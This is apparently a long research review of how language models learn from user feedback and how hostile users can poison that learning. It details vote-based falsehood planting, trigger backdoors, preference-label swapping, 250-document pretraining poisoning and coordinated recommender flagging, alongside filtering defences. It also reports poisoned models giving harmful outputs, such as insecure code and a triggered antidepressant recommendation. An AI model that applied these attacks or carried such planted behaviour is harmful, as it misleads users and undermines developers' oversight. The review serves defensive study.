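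The only large gain was Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the same model lost 1.2 points in maths and coding. The other three models gained 0.9 to 2.6 points on AlpacaEval. Many of the remaining changes are tiny. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 0.2 points amounts to one more prompt answered correctly. The models mostly learned to give answers that a judge prefers and to follow instructions slightly better. They showed little sign of learning new facts. Qwen3-8B scored about 36.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both before and after training.

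The gains seem to have come from the users' reactions rather than the logged answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the answers in WildFeedback, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and it did worse on every other test except creative writing. The drop makes sense because users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations.

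Selecting the conversations also helped. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 points in maths and coding with the selected conversations. With 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points in maths and coding. Selecting conversations is a form of curated training, but the curators looked for conversations that contained feedback and did not check whether the feedback was right.

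### Adapting to one person

SDPO had much larger effects when the model learned from a single simulated user. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a language model play a user who wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test of 1,500 interactions, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. One of these simulated users disliked empty praise, so feedback can also reduce flattery if users object to it.

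These tests measured only style. The judge was instructed to ignore whether the answers were correct, so a model whose answers became brief and pleasant to read but incorrect would also have won.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly fast learning with a different method. A separate model reads each user's reply, votes several times on whether the previous answer was good, and writes a short hint if the reply contains a real correction. With simulated users from several professions, the system adapted to each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. To keep training stable, the method also limits how strongly a hint can affect any single token. This limit applies only to one message's effect on one token, so it is not an influence cap.

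### Irrelevant and misleading replies

Users often change the subject, and a method that learns from every message could learn the wrong things when they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined the token scores for related and unrelated replies. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores. When the user asked for 27 times 4, all the scores were close to zero, because the multiplication has no bearing on how to write the email. Occasionally a change of subject slightly raised the scores, as if the user had been content with the answer.

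Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test deliberately misleading replies. A false correction is relevant to the answer, so the mechanism that filters out the arithmetic question does not protect against it. They acknowledge that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that users might steer a continually learning model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. They suggest, but did not try, adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message to guide how the model interprets that message.

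Their own mathematics also shows why the problem is hard. They assume that users tend to send replies they value and that the model draws ideal statistical conclusions from each reply. Averaged over the replies a user might send, the log ratio for a whole answer is then

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where *r* is how much that user values the answer and *Z* is a normalizing term. Under these assumptions, SDPO serves whoever wrote the reply. If a hostile user values false answers, *r* is high for false answers.

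### Lessons from records of use

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have the model extract general lessons from its interactions before training. The model reads 15 to 50 records of its own attempts at a task, adding lessons to a list as it goes. A frozen copy of the model with these lessons in its prompt then serves as the teacher for a copy without them. The improved model produces new records, and the cycle repeats.

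Dong and colleagues tested this on two small text games. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a nine-square grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to infer them from messages, such as a notice that a move had hit a wall. The table shows the share of new maps the models solved.

| Game and model | Material | No experience | Material in the prompt | After training on it |
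|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw records | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Extracted lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from a larger model | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from its own records | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Lessons extracted from records nearly tripled the success rate in Sokoban, while training on the raw records had almost no benefit. In Frozen Lake, a model learned more from its own experience than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's lessons described strategies the smaller one could not carry out. The training hardly affected the model's score on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

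These gains are much larger than those from WildChat, but the task was much easier to learn from because a game has fixed rules and always reports the result of a move correctly. Dong and colleagues did not test human users or hostile feedback, and they trained on the extracted lessons without first selecting the good ones. The design suggests that if false records led the model to write a false lesson, that lesson could influence many training examples at once. It also suggests that a developer could review the lessons before training, since a person can read a list of lessons much faster than thousands of conversations.

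### Deciding which feedback should change the model

A user's reply often mixes several requests. For example, a user might correct a fact, ask for a comparison with a kitchen and request a poem about something else. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method that splits a reply into such parts and labels each one. SLIFT labels a part Fix if ignoring it would make the answer wrong or incomplete, as with the corrected fact. Spec is for compatible but optional requests, such as the kitchen comparison. Null is for separate tasks, such as the poem, and for remarks that are ambiguous or conflict with the original request.

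SLIFT uses each label differently. It trains a small set of additional weights on the Fix parts, using a version of SDPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model. These weights determine the model's default behaviour. SLIFT trains a second set of weights on the Spec parts to decide whether a finished answer should get an optional refinement. If so, the model revises the answer once. Null parts have no effect. The original model does all the sorting, so the method needs no stronger model.

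Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B on 15,000 real interactions from WildFB, a collection also derived from WildChat. For Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the feedback parts were Fix, 42.9% were Spec and 37.7% were Null. The table below gives Qwen3-8B's scores in per cent. The last column shows how often an automatic judge preferred its answers to the logged ones.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro | Preferred to logged answer |
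|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.55 | 44.51 | 62.32 | 77.36 |
| SDPO on whole replies | 79.82 | 41.76 | 60.47 | 75.68 |
| SLIFT, Fix parts only | 84.40 | 47.02 | 62.15 | 77.46 |
| SLIFT, Fix and Spec parts | 86.44 | 47.68 | 62.15 | 78.76 |

Most of the gain on AlpacaEval came from the Fix parts, which made up only a fifth of the feedback, except for Ministral3-14B, where most of the gain came from the Spec parts. Discarding feedback therefore does not always reduce what a model learns, but the method had to discard the right parts. When Li and colleagues sorted feedback without looking at the original task, Ministral3-14B lost nearly all of its gain on AlpacaEval.

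In Li and colleagues' study, SDPO lowered all four scores for both models, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues found that it improved Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues' experiment was not an exact replication, because they used a different selection of conversations and trained a small set of additional weights. But Kleine Buening and colleagues also found smaller gains when the conversations were less carefully chosen. Together, the results suggest that learning from whole replies brings a modest benefit at best and can make a model worse if the data or the training set-up changes.

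Li and colleagues also measured how much of the feedback was usable. A language model judged whether each reply was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Replies from simulated users met all four conditions 97.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for real users. Matching the kinds of task across the two groups barely narrowed the gap. Experiments with simulated users, including the tests of personal adaptation above, therefore probably overstate how fast a model would learn from real people. SLIFT also produced larger gains with simulated feedback than with real feedback. On MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9.

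The study did not test hostile feedback. SLIFT's sorting could stop some of it, such as an irrelevant demand, but a false drug dose presented as a correction looks like a Fix. If the model doesn't know the right dose, it may accept the false one and learn to give it by default. The model may also label the nurse's true correction Null if it doesn't recognize that the new dose is necessary.

### Why stronger learning may make a model easier to mislead

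A method like SDPO learns more from messages that change the model's probabilities more. Suppose a chatbot is asked for the boiling point of water at sea level in degrees Celsius and gives "100" a probability of 90%. A user then falsely replies that the answer is 90. If the reply lowers the probability of "100" to 45%, the token's score is −0.7. If the model relies on the reply more heavily and the probability falls to 9%, the score is −2.3, more than three times as strong. A true correction would gain strength in the same way, so heavier reliance on replies gives both honest users and poisoners more influence unless the model can tell whose correction is true.

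A written reply, unlike a rating, can also include a replacement for what the model wrote. Some versions of SDPO, including the one in SLIFT, compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the false reply could make "90" more likely where the model had written "100".

This argument is an inference, because none of the three studies varied how heavily a model relied on users' messages and measured both the learning and the damage. Other experiments support parts of it. On the benefits, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* that a model trained on step-by-step criticism of its reasoning scored 16.11 points higher than one trained only on whether its answers were right. But *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains from adding feedback to the teacher's prompt.

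There is also evidence that models give too much weight to false criticism. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told models that their answers to chemistry questions were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. The researchers did not train the models on these changes, but SDPO takes its training signal from the same kind of change in response to feedback. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded on average 13 percentage points more often when models learned from the hostile messages within a session than when the same models received the messages without learning.

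Useful and harmful learning can also increase together. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied AI agents that learn by storing procedures for later use instead of changing their weights. After three malicious tasks, the agents' rate of unsafe behaviour in later work rose from 16.0% to 35.3%, and their rate of useful reuse rose from 30.0% to 55.3%.

The outcome is different if the feedback comes from a source the developer trusts. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B while another model sent it hostile messages designed to make it break its instructions. A separate checker decided whether each response had followed its instructions, so the attacker had no control over the feedback. The share of responses that followed the instructions rose from 27.2% to 75.2%, compared with 49.0% for the best method that learned from numerical rewards alone.

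## Experiments in which hostile users supply the feedback

In the CLaaS experiment, a trusted checker supplied the feedback, but a provider that trains on users' ratings lets hostile users supply some of it. Since 2023, researchers have measured what such users can do, mostly on small open models. The results depend heavily on how much of the training data the attacker controls.

### An attacker who can only write prompts and vote

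Hillel and colleagues studied a lone user, who has to get the model itself to write the falsehood. The user writes a prompt that makes the model sometimes give the false answer and otherwise give the true one. The user then approves the false answers, rejects the true ones, and waits for the developer to train on the votes.

The attack works only if the model gives the false answer sometimes but not always. The attacker can't approve an answer that never appears, and training can't raise the probability of one that always does. The log ratio *r* compares an answer's new probability with its old one. It can reach 0.69 for a false answer that the old model gave half the time, but only 0.01 for one it gave 99% of the time, because the new probability can't exceed 100%.

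The votes help the attacker only if their effect spreads from the attacker's odd prompts to other people's questions. It can spread because the same weights produce the answers to both. The attack works better when the two kinds of prompt are similar.

The first step, getting the model to write a falsehood, was easy. Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the false statement in 68% of attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 47%. This step also works on stronger models, since GPT-5, a far larger commercial model, did so in 43%. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on such votes.

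The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers. A tenth of these were hostile, and the rest came from a public collection that stood in for honest users' feedback. No real users took part. A script assembled the hostile records and set the votes, so the experiments show how such votes would affect a model if they reached its training data.

Hillel and colleagues tried three kinds of falsehood: an invented African animal called the wag, false financial news such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index, and insecure code that skips the check that a program is talking to the genuine server. The table shows how often the trained model chose the false option in multiple-choice tests, and how often it produced the falsehood when given no options.

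| Falsehood | Method | Hostile items | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% (5% before) | Model mostly kept its old answer |
| Financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% before) | Model mostly kept its old answer |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
| Invented facts | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |

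There are two figures for the invented animal because Hillel and colleagues tried two types of hostile prompt. The figure was higher for the type that also contained the ordinary question.

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a release check that measured only general ability would have passed the poisoned models.

### Choosing a falsehood and volunteering one

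The multiple-choice questions generally offered two statements, so a model guessing at random would pick the false one half the time. At 51%, the model no longer reliably rejected the false claim that the wag exists, but it did not clearly favour that claim either. The 65% and 81% figures show a real preference for the false statement.

The financial news result also needs caution, because the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to generate false information about finance, and argue that the high starting rate makes their result conservative. It may instead mean that the model was easy to mislead, since its training data could not include later market events.

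Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to poison. Hillel and colleagues made 45 training runs, varying the amount of data up to 5,000 items and the hostile share up to 40%. When they asked about the animal or the news without offering options, the model answered as it had before the attack. The falsehoods appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile items out of 10,000, where they were in 16% of answers. The researchers suspect that more hostile feedback would close the gap between open-ended questions and those with options, but an attacker who supplies half of all feedback is very different from the lone user they set out to study.

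The wording of the tests probably explains much of the difference. Multiple-choice questions include the false statement, as the attacker's prompts do, so the model only has to select it. Open questions don't include it, so the model has to generate the falsehood from its weights. By this reasoning, a person who asks a chatbot whether the S&P 500 really fell by 9% is at more risk of being misled than one who asks how the market is doing.

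Another experiment by Hillel and colleagues shows how much an attacker is limited by having to work through the model. They put hostile examples directly into the training data, pairing the ordinary question with the false answer. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers, so preference tuning can evidently teach a model new "facts". A lone user has difficulty doing this because an unpoisoned model rarely gives the false answer to the ordinary question, and the user therefore seldom has a chance to approve it.

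Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 hostile items. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to make it assert something it has learned is untrue. Programmers sometimes switch off the server check, and the model's training data included examples of this. If the explanation is right, an outdated drug dose that many older texts repeat would be easier to promote than an invented one, though they did not test this.

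The attack was also much weaker under DPO, the method that learns from pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple-choice tests and call it comparable to KTO. They don't make clear whether 11% is the rate itself or the increase over the original model, but either is far below the KTO result. They tried only one size of data set with DPO and kept the settings close to those for KTO, which may partly explain the weaker effect. The evidence that a lone voter can plant facts therefore comes almost entirely from one training method.

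### Earlier attacks with access to the training data

Before 2025, most researchers gave the attacker more power. Many studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. An early example is *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), which warned that companies were building training sets out of their users' data. It showed that outsiders who contributed examples could make a model err systematically on prompts with the trigger while staying accurate on ordinary ones.

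In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who wants a chatbot to write longer answers, which cost customers more when a provider charges by the token. The annotator can only swap which of two answers is labelled better. The attack searches the whole data set for pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, discards those where a swap would noticeably affect safety training, and swaps the labels on the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length.

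Swapping 5% of the labels in this way raised the average answer length from 63 tokens to 86. The poisoned model wrote the longer answer in 73% of comparisons with a clean one, against 57% when the swaps were random. Two equally wordy models would each write the longer answer about half the time. Careful selection also hid the attack better, since the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to only 9.9%, compared with 13.7% after random swaps. But a real annotator sees only the pairs the company sends them, so they could not pick the most effective 5% from all annotators' pairs.

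In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in which hostile users write prompts but cannot rate the answers. The developer's own reward model, a program that predicts human approval, scores the answers instead. The users look for prompts that produce toxic answers the reward model still scores highly. When such prompts made up 1% of the data, toxicity was up to twice as high whenever a chosen trigger word appeared. A developer who reuses users' prompts is therefore still exposed to manipulation, even if it ignores their votes.

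In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) examined direct preference optimization (DPO) using about 42,500 pairs of answers from a public data set meant to teach harmlessness. In some pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the harmful answer became the preferred one. They chose these pairs by training a model on the clean data and ranking every pair by how strongly that model favoured the harmless answer.

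GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, poisoning 212 pairs selected this way (0.5% of the total) produced an average rating of 3.42. Random selection needed 4% of the data, or about 1,700 pairs, to reach 3.43. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the method had no advantage over random selection.

The attack was far harder without a trigger. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose pairs carefully, they had to swap 25% of them to match the effect of swapping half the pairs at random. The pairs most useful for attacking Llama 2 also barely overlapped with those for two other models, so an outsider could not reliably find them by studying a different system. The published version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), adds that existing methods for spotting anomalous data missed these attacks.

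DPO was also more vulnerable with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. A developer can strengthen this penalty, but it applies to everything the model learns, including honest users' corrections.

DPO looks fragile in their study and fairly robust in Hillel and colleagues' because they assumed an attacker with more access. An attacker who can choose among thousands of existing pairs and edit the prompts needs only a few hundred of them, whereas the lone voter can do neither. Even with access to the data, attacks on preferences are less predictable than some others. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes this to the fact that swapping a label affects the trained model less directly than changing a numerical reward. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the first successful attack on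 the older method, which uses a separate reward model, took a possibly impractical amount of poisoned data.

Researchers still publish attacks that assume the attacker has access to the training data. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a counselling model that recommended one antidepressant after a trigger. Poisoning a small share of the training examples was enough to cause this, and neither automatic tests nor professional reviewers found much decline in the model's ordinary counselling. Such studies are most relevant to companies that buy training data or hire outside annotators. They apply to user feedback only if the developer trains a model to reproduce user-written text.

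### The 250-document result

The best-known recent result on poisoning also concerns text that the attacker writes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

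The poisoned documents were meant to train a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. In the largest models' training data, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the tokens.

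Souly and colleagues found that poisoning the largest models took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer because nobody could plausibly write that share of a huge data set.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later, smaller stage of training that more closely resembles learning from users. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

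These experiments don't show that 250 thumbs-up ratings could poison a chatbot, because the attacker wrote every word of the poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues found that an attacker is much weaker when the model writes the answers. The trigger was also a phrase that clean documents would hardly ever contain, so the clean data didn't contradict what the model learned from the poisoned examples. By contrast, a hostile user who wants to change the answer to a common question competes with honest users who rate the same answer. Ordinary people never type the trigger, so a backdoor would mislead them only if the attacker could get the trigger into their prompts.

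Writing gibberish is also easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples. They did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. However, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a gibberish backdoor outlasted later training even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. In the same study, poisoning shifted models' preferences between rival products without any trigger, so it could affect every user who asked for a comparison.

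### The number of hostile items and their share

Hillel and colleagues found evidence that the number of hostile items also matters more than their share of the feedback when the attacker can only vote. When 100 hostile items on financial news were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that this is because the hostile items all push the weights in one direction, while feedback on other subjects, such as recipes and poems, pushes in unrelated directions and cancels little of the effect.

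This is consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, in which the adversary's power depends on their share of the data, because the theorem concerns errors across all the examples a system will handle. An adversary with 1% of the data can force an error rate of about 1%, and questions about one headline make up far less than 1% of what people ask a chatbot. The share limits the total damage, while the number of false items needed to teach the system one particular falsehood probably depends on how many honest items bear on the same question. In the newsletter example, the adversary needed 100 false labels because honest users had labelled 100 newsletters. On a subject that nobody else rates, a handful of votes might be enough.

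If a developer caps each account's share of the feedback in an update, an account may supply more ratings when the total is larger. A cap of 0.01% allows ten ratings per account out of 100,000, but 1,000 out of 10 million, which is five times the number of hostile items in Hillel and colleagues' main experiments. A cap set as a fixed number of ratings does not loosen as the service grows.

*PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models and found that larger ones were not inherently safer. It also found that the effect of an attack rose steadily with the poisoned share of the preference data. This does not settle whether only the number of poisoned examples matters, because the share and the number rise together in a data set of fixed size.

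*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments that started with 600 poisoned examples meant to give a small model a particular persona. Adding clean examples could make the persona stronger, but only if they were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. When general instruction data was added instead, the model almost never showed the persona. So a developer cannot judge the danger from the number of poisoned examples alone, or assume that more clean data will dilute it.

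### Coordinated "Not Interested" votes

Unlike most chatbots, recommenders often use simple votes to adjust one setting for everyone. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a group coordinates its use of a "Not Interested" button on a video platform. The system predicts how likely each user is to flag each video and removes videos whose predicted risk is above a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the average share of flagged videos in a sample of users stays below a limit α, which the platform chooses. It replaces the removed videos with ones the user has already watched without complaint.

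Hostile users who flag many videos use up part of this limit. If *K* of the *Q* users in the sample are hostile and flag a share *s* of the videos in their lists, then the share of unwanted videos that honest users see is, on average, at most

$$\max\left(0,\ \alpha-\frac{K}{Q+1}\,s\right)$$

Suppose the platform tolerates 2% unwanted videos and 1% of users flag everything. Their flags use up about half of the allowance, so the system must keep the rate among honest users to about 1%, twice as strict as the platform intended. The stricter filter removes videos people would have liked. Honest users rarely flag videos (at a rate of about 0.002% in the data De Toni and colleagues used), so even a small group that flags everything can submit more flags than they do.

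The researchers simulated such groups with records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video service. Hostile users making up 1% of the sample, about 40 people, cut the quality of honest users' rankings by up to 20%. During the attack, up to 80% of the recommended videos were ones the user had already seen.

This worst case requires the group to know the system's hidden risk scores and to flag the videos it considers safest. Those videos stay in the lists longest as the filter tightens, so complaints about them keep counting. Groups that chose videos by visible signs, such as the number of likes, did much less harm. When 0.2% of users flagged a tenth of the videos they saw, ranking quality fell by about 10% if they knew the scores and about 2% if they chose by likes. Groups without the scores had little effect when they flagged under 1% of videos, a rate at which they might escape notice.

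The groups also could not suppress a topic of their choice. Flagging videos with one tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than flagging the same number at random, because the threshold depends on how many videos users flag, not which ones. This protection may disappear in a system that also retrains its recommender on the votes, which De Toni and colleagues did not do. They cite an earlier simulation with retraining, in which fans who controlled 0.01% of the training data substantially raised an artist's visibility by reordering their playlists.

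Giving each user a separate threshold removed most of the harm. Each person's flags then affected only their own recommendations, and the number of repeated videos fell by about 99%. But the threshold no longer reflects other people's experience, so new users have to start with a default. This is acceptable for matters of taste, such as which videos to watch.

Coordinated groups of real people can also be cheap to hire. De Toni and colleagues cite research in which engagement from 100 real users cost between $0.80 and $3. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates coordinated accounts over many rounds of recommendation and tests defences against them. These defences use a risk label that the simulator supplies, whereas a real platform would have to estimate the risk and would sometimes get it wrong.

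### What the experiments leave open about commercial chatbots

All the attacks on chatbots described here took place in laboratories, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. Providers publish little about which ratings they use to update their models, and some ratings may only help staff find problems. Ratings left out of an update cannot poison the model, but the published experiments start with hostile ratings already included.

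These experiments may overstate the danger. Two hundred votes on prompts with the same unusual form would be easy to notice, and a provider that discards near-duplicates might remove most of them without knowing they were hostile. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists other warning signs, including a high rate of submissions, a sudden shift in ratings and votes that arrive at regular intervals. A provider may also train the model further after preference tuning, weakening the effect of the votes.

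The experiments may also understate the risk in other ways. Hillel and colleagues trained each model on one collection of votes, whereas a company that updates its chatbot every month gives a patient attacker many attempts. A real attacker could also vary the prompts and spread the votes over several accounts. Larger models may know more and so resist falsehoods better, but they also tend to learn from fewer examples, and experiments with 7-billion-parameter models cannot show which effect is stronger.

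Tests of systems that learn during use do not settle the matter either. Feng and colleagues found that most of the added risk in their experiments came from the text the model learned from, but the changes to the model vanished at the end of the session and never reached another user. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, identifies thumbs-up ratings as a possible way to poison continually trained models without inside access, but does not describe a case.

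Outsiders cannot easily find out whether a deployed service is vulnerable to this attack, because a realistic test would mean trying to poison a service that other people use. A provider could run the test safely before release. It could have test accounts vote for a harmless invented fact, such as the existence of the wag, pass those votes through its normal filters, and check whether the next model repeats the claim when asked an open question. Hillel and colleagues say they have contacted major providers about the attack.

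## Experiments on telling honest users from hostile ones

In the previous section's experiments, the hostile votes went straight into training. A developer who practises curated training would first try to find and remove them by checking how well each label agrees with other people's labels, the same user's other labels, or examples the developer already trusts.

### The SafetyMix benchmark

Meta studied this problem in 2022, when it was planning to train a public chatbot on its users' conversations. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a benchmark for methods that filter out hostile feedback. Each test trains a small classifier, with 128 million parameters, to sort messages into safe and unsafe. The training set has 200 messages, about ten from each user. Paid workers wrote the messages, but the researchers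 simulated the users by assigning messages to them and then corrupting the hostile users' labels.

In the main tests, half the users were hostile, and all the hostile users in a test behaved the same way. Label flippers gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Another type did the same with trickier messages, such as abuse without swear words. Lazy users chose 80% of their labels at random. One type marked everything safe, and another marked everything unsafe. The most difficult type sent only disguised abuse and marked all of it safe.

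Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 new messages with correct labels. They averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would have an error of 50%.

### Filtering by message and by user

The main defences all begin by cross-checking the labels. The program splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and has that model predict the labels in the part it has not seen. It repeats this until it has a prediction for every message. The simplest filter then removes each message whose label disagrees with the prediction. This can work against label flippers because they corrupt 40% of all labels (80% of half the data), so the models still learn mostly from correct labels.

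A stricter filter counts how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions and drops everything from users who exceed a limit. This also discards a hostile user's occasional correct labels. A combined filter drops the worst users and then removes suspicious messages from the rest.

The fourth defence gives each message a score that also depends on its author's other messages:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g$$

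Here *f(x)* is the probability that the cross-check model assigns to the user's chosen label, *g* is the average of this probability over the user's other messages, and α sets the weight of each. Suppose α is 0.5 and a user marks a message "safe". The model considers that label 60% likely but gives the user's other labels an average of only 20%. The score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the message, although the label looked plausible by itself. If the user's other labels had averaged 90%, the score would have been 0.75. A good record can also protect an unusual label, since with the same 90% average, a label that the model considers only 20% likely scores 0.55 and stays in the training data.

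The table gives the classifier's error in per cent. In the last row, the researchers removed exactly the hostile material, which they could do because they had created it.

| Defence | No hostile users | Label flippers | Everything marked safe | Random labels | Disguised abuse marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 21 | 16 | 21 |
| Remove messages | 5 | 19 | 20 | 8 | 31 |
| Remove users | 6 | 23 | 20 | 13 | 38 |
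| Remove users and messages | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Blended score | 4 | 15 | 17 | 9 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Against label flippers, filtering by message cut the error from 31% to 19%, and filtering by both user and message cut it to 12%. Even perfect removal left an error of 8%, because the classifier had fewer messages to learn from. When every user was honest, the filters raised the error by at most two percentage points, a small example of the loss from distrusting honest users that Resnick and Sami calculated. These figures are averages of five or ten runs with tiny training sets, so differences of a point or two mean little.

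### Why the filters failed against disguised abuse

When hostile users sent only disguised abuse marked safe, the combined filter raised the error from 21% to 28%, and dropping whole users raised it to 38%, because both methods removed the wrong messages. Removing only the hostile messages, and all of them, would have lowered the error to 5%, so the honest messages were enough to train a good classifier.

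Ju and colleagues point out that the training data contained no correctly labelled disguised abuse, because the honest users in these tests sent only ordinary messages. The cross-check models therefore learned from every part of the data that disguised abuse was safe, and their predictions agreed with the hostile labels. They were also likely to disagree with honest users who had marked somewhat similar messages unsafe. Fewer than a third of the messages that the simplest filter removed were hostile.

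The filter hurt the classifier by deleting these honest labels, because there were so few of them. About 10% of the messages in the collection Ju and colleagues drew from were unsafe. If the same was true of the honest users' 100 or so messages, the classifier had only about ten correct examples of abuse to learn from, even before the filter deleted any. A milder method, which blended users' labels with the model's own predictions and removed nothing, left the error at 21%.

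The same weakness could help someone plant a false fact in a chatbot. The cross-check detects ratings that contradict those of other users, so it misses a hostile user who picks a subject nobody else rates. If all the ratings about an invented animal come from the attacker, for example, a model trained on some of them will score the others as plausible.

### BlenderBot 3's public deployment

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had paid workers assess users' messages to the chatbot. The workers judged 31% of the messages to be poor. They judged 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

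Ju and colleagues tried their filters on 527 messages from 81 of these conversations. An existing safety classifier scored each message, and the blended score combined this score with the average for the author's other messages. The blended score picked out poor messages more accurately than the message's own score did. But the users had not labelled these messages, so the check showed that people who send poor messages tend to send several, and did not test whether the method could find false ratings.

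Rude users may still rate answers honestly. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, classed about 30% of the people who talked to BlenderBot 3 as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in their conversations. When these people liked an answer, paid workers agreed that it was good 81% of the time, compared with 92% for ordinary conversations. The workers agreed with both groups about equally often on which answers were off topic. Dropping everyone who insulted the chatbot would therefore lose a lot of genuine feedback.

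Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model on various kinds of feedback. They removed ratings from users who disagreed too often with the cross-check.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, filtered by user | 82.0% |
| Paid workers' labels | 88.8% |
| Paid workers' labels and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

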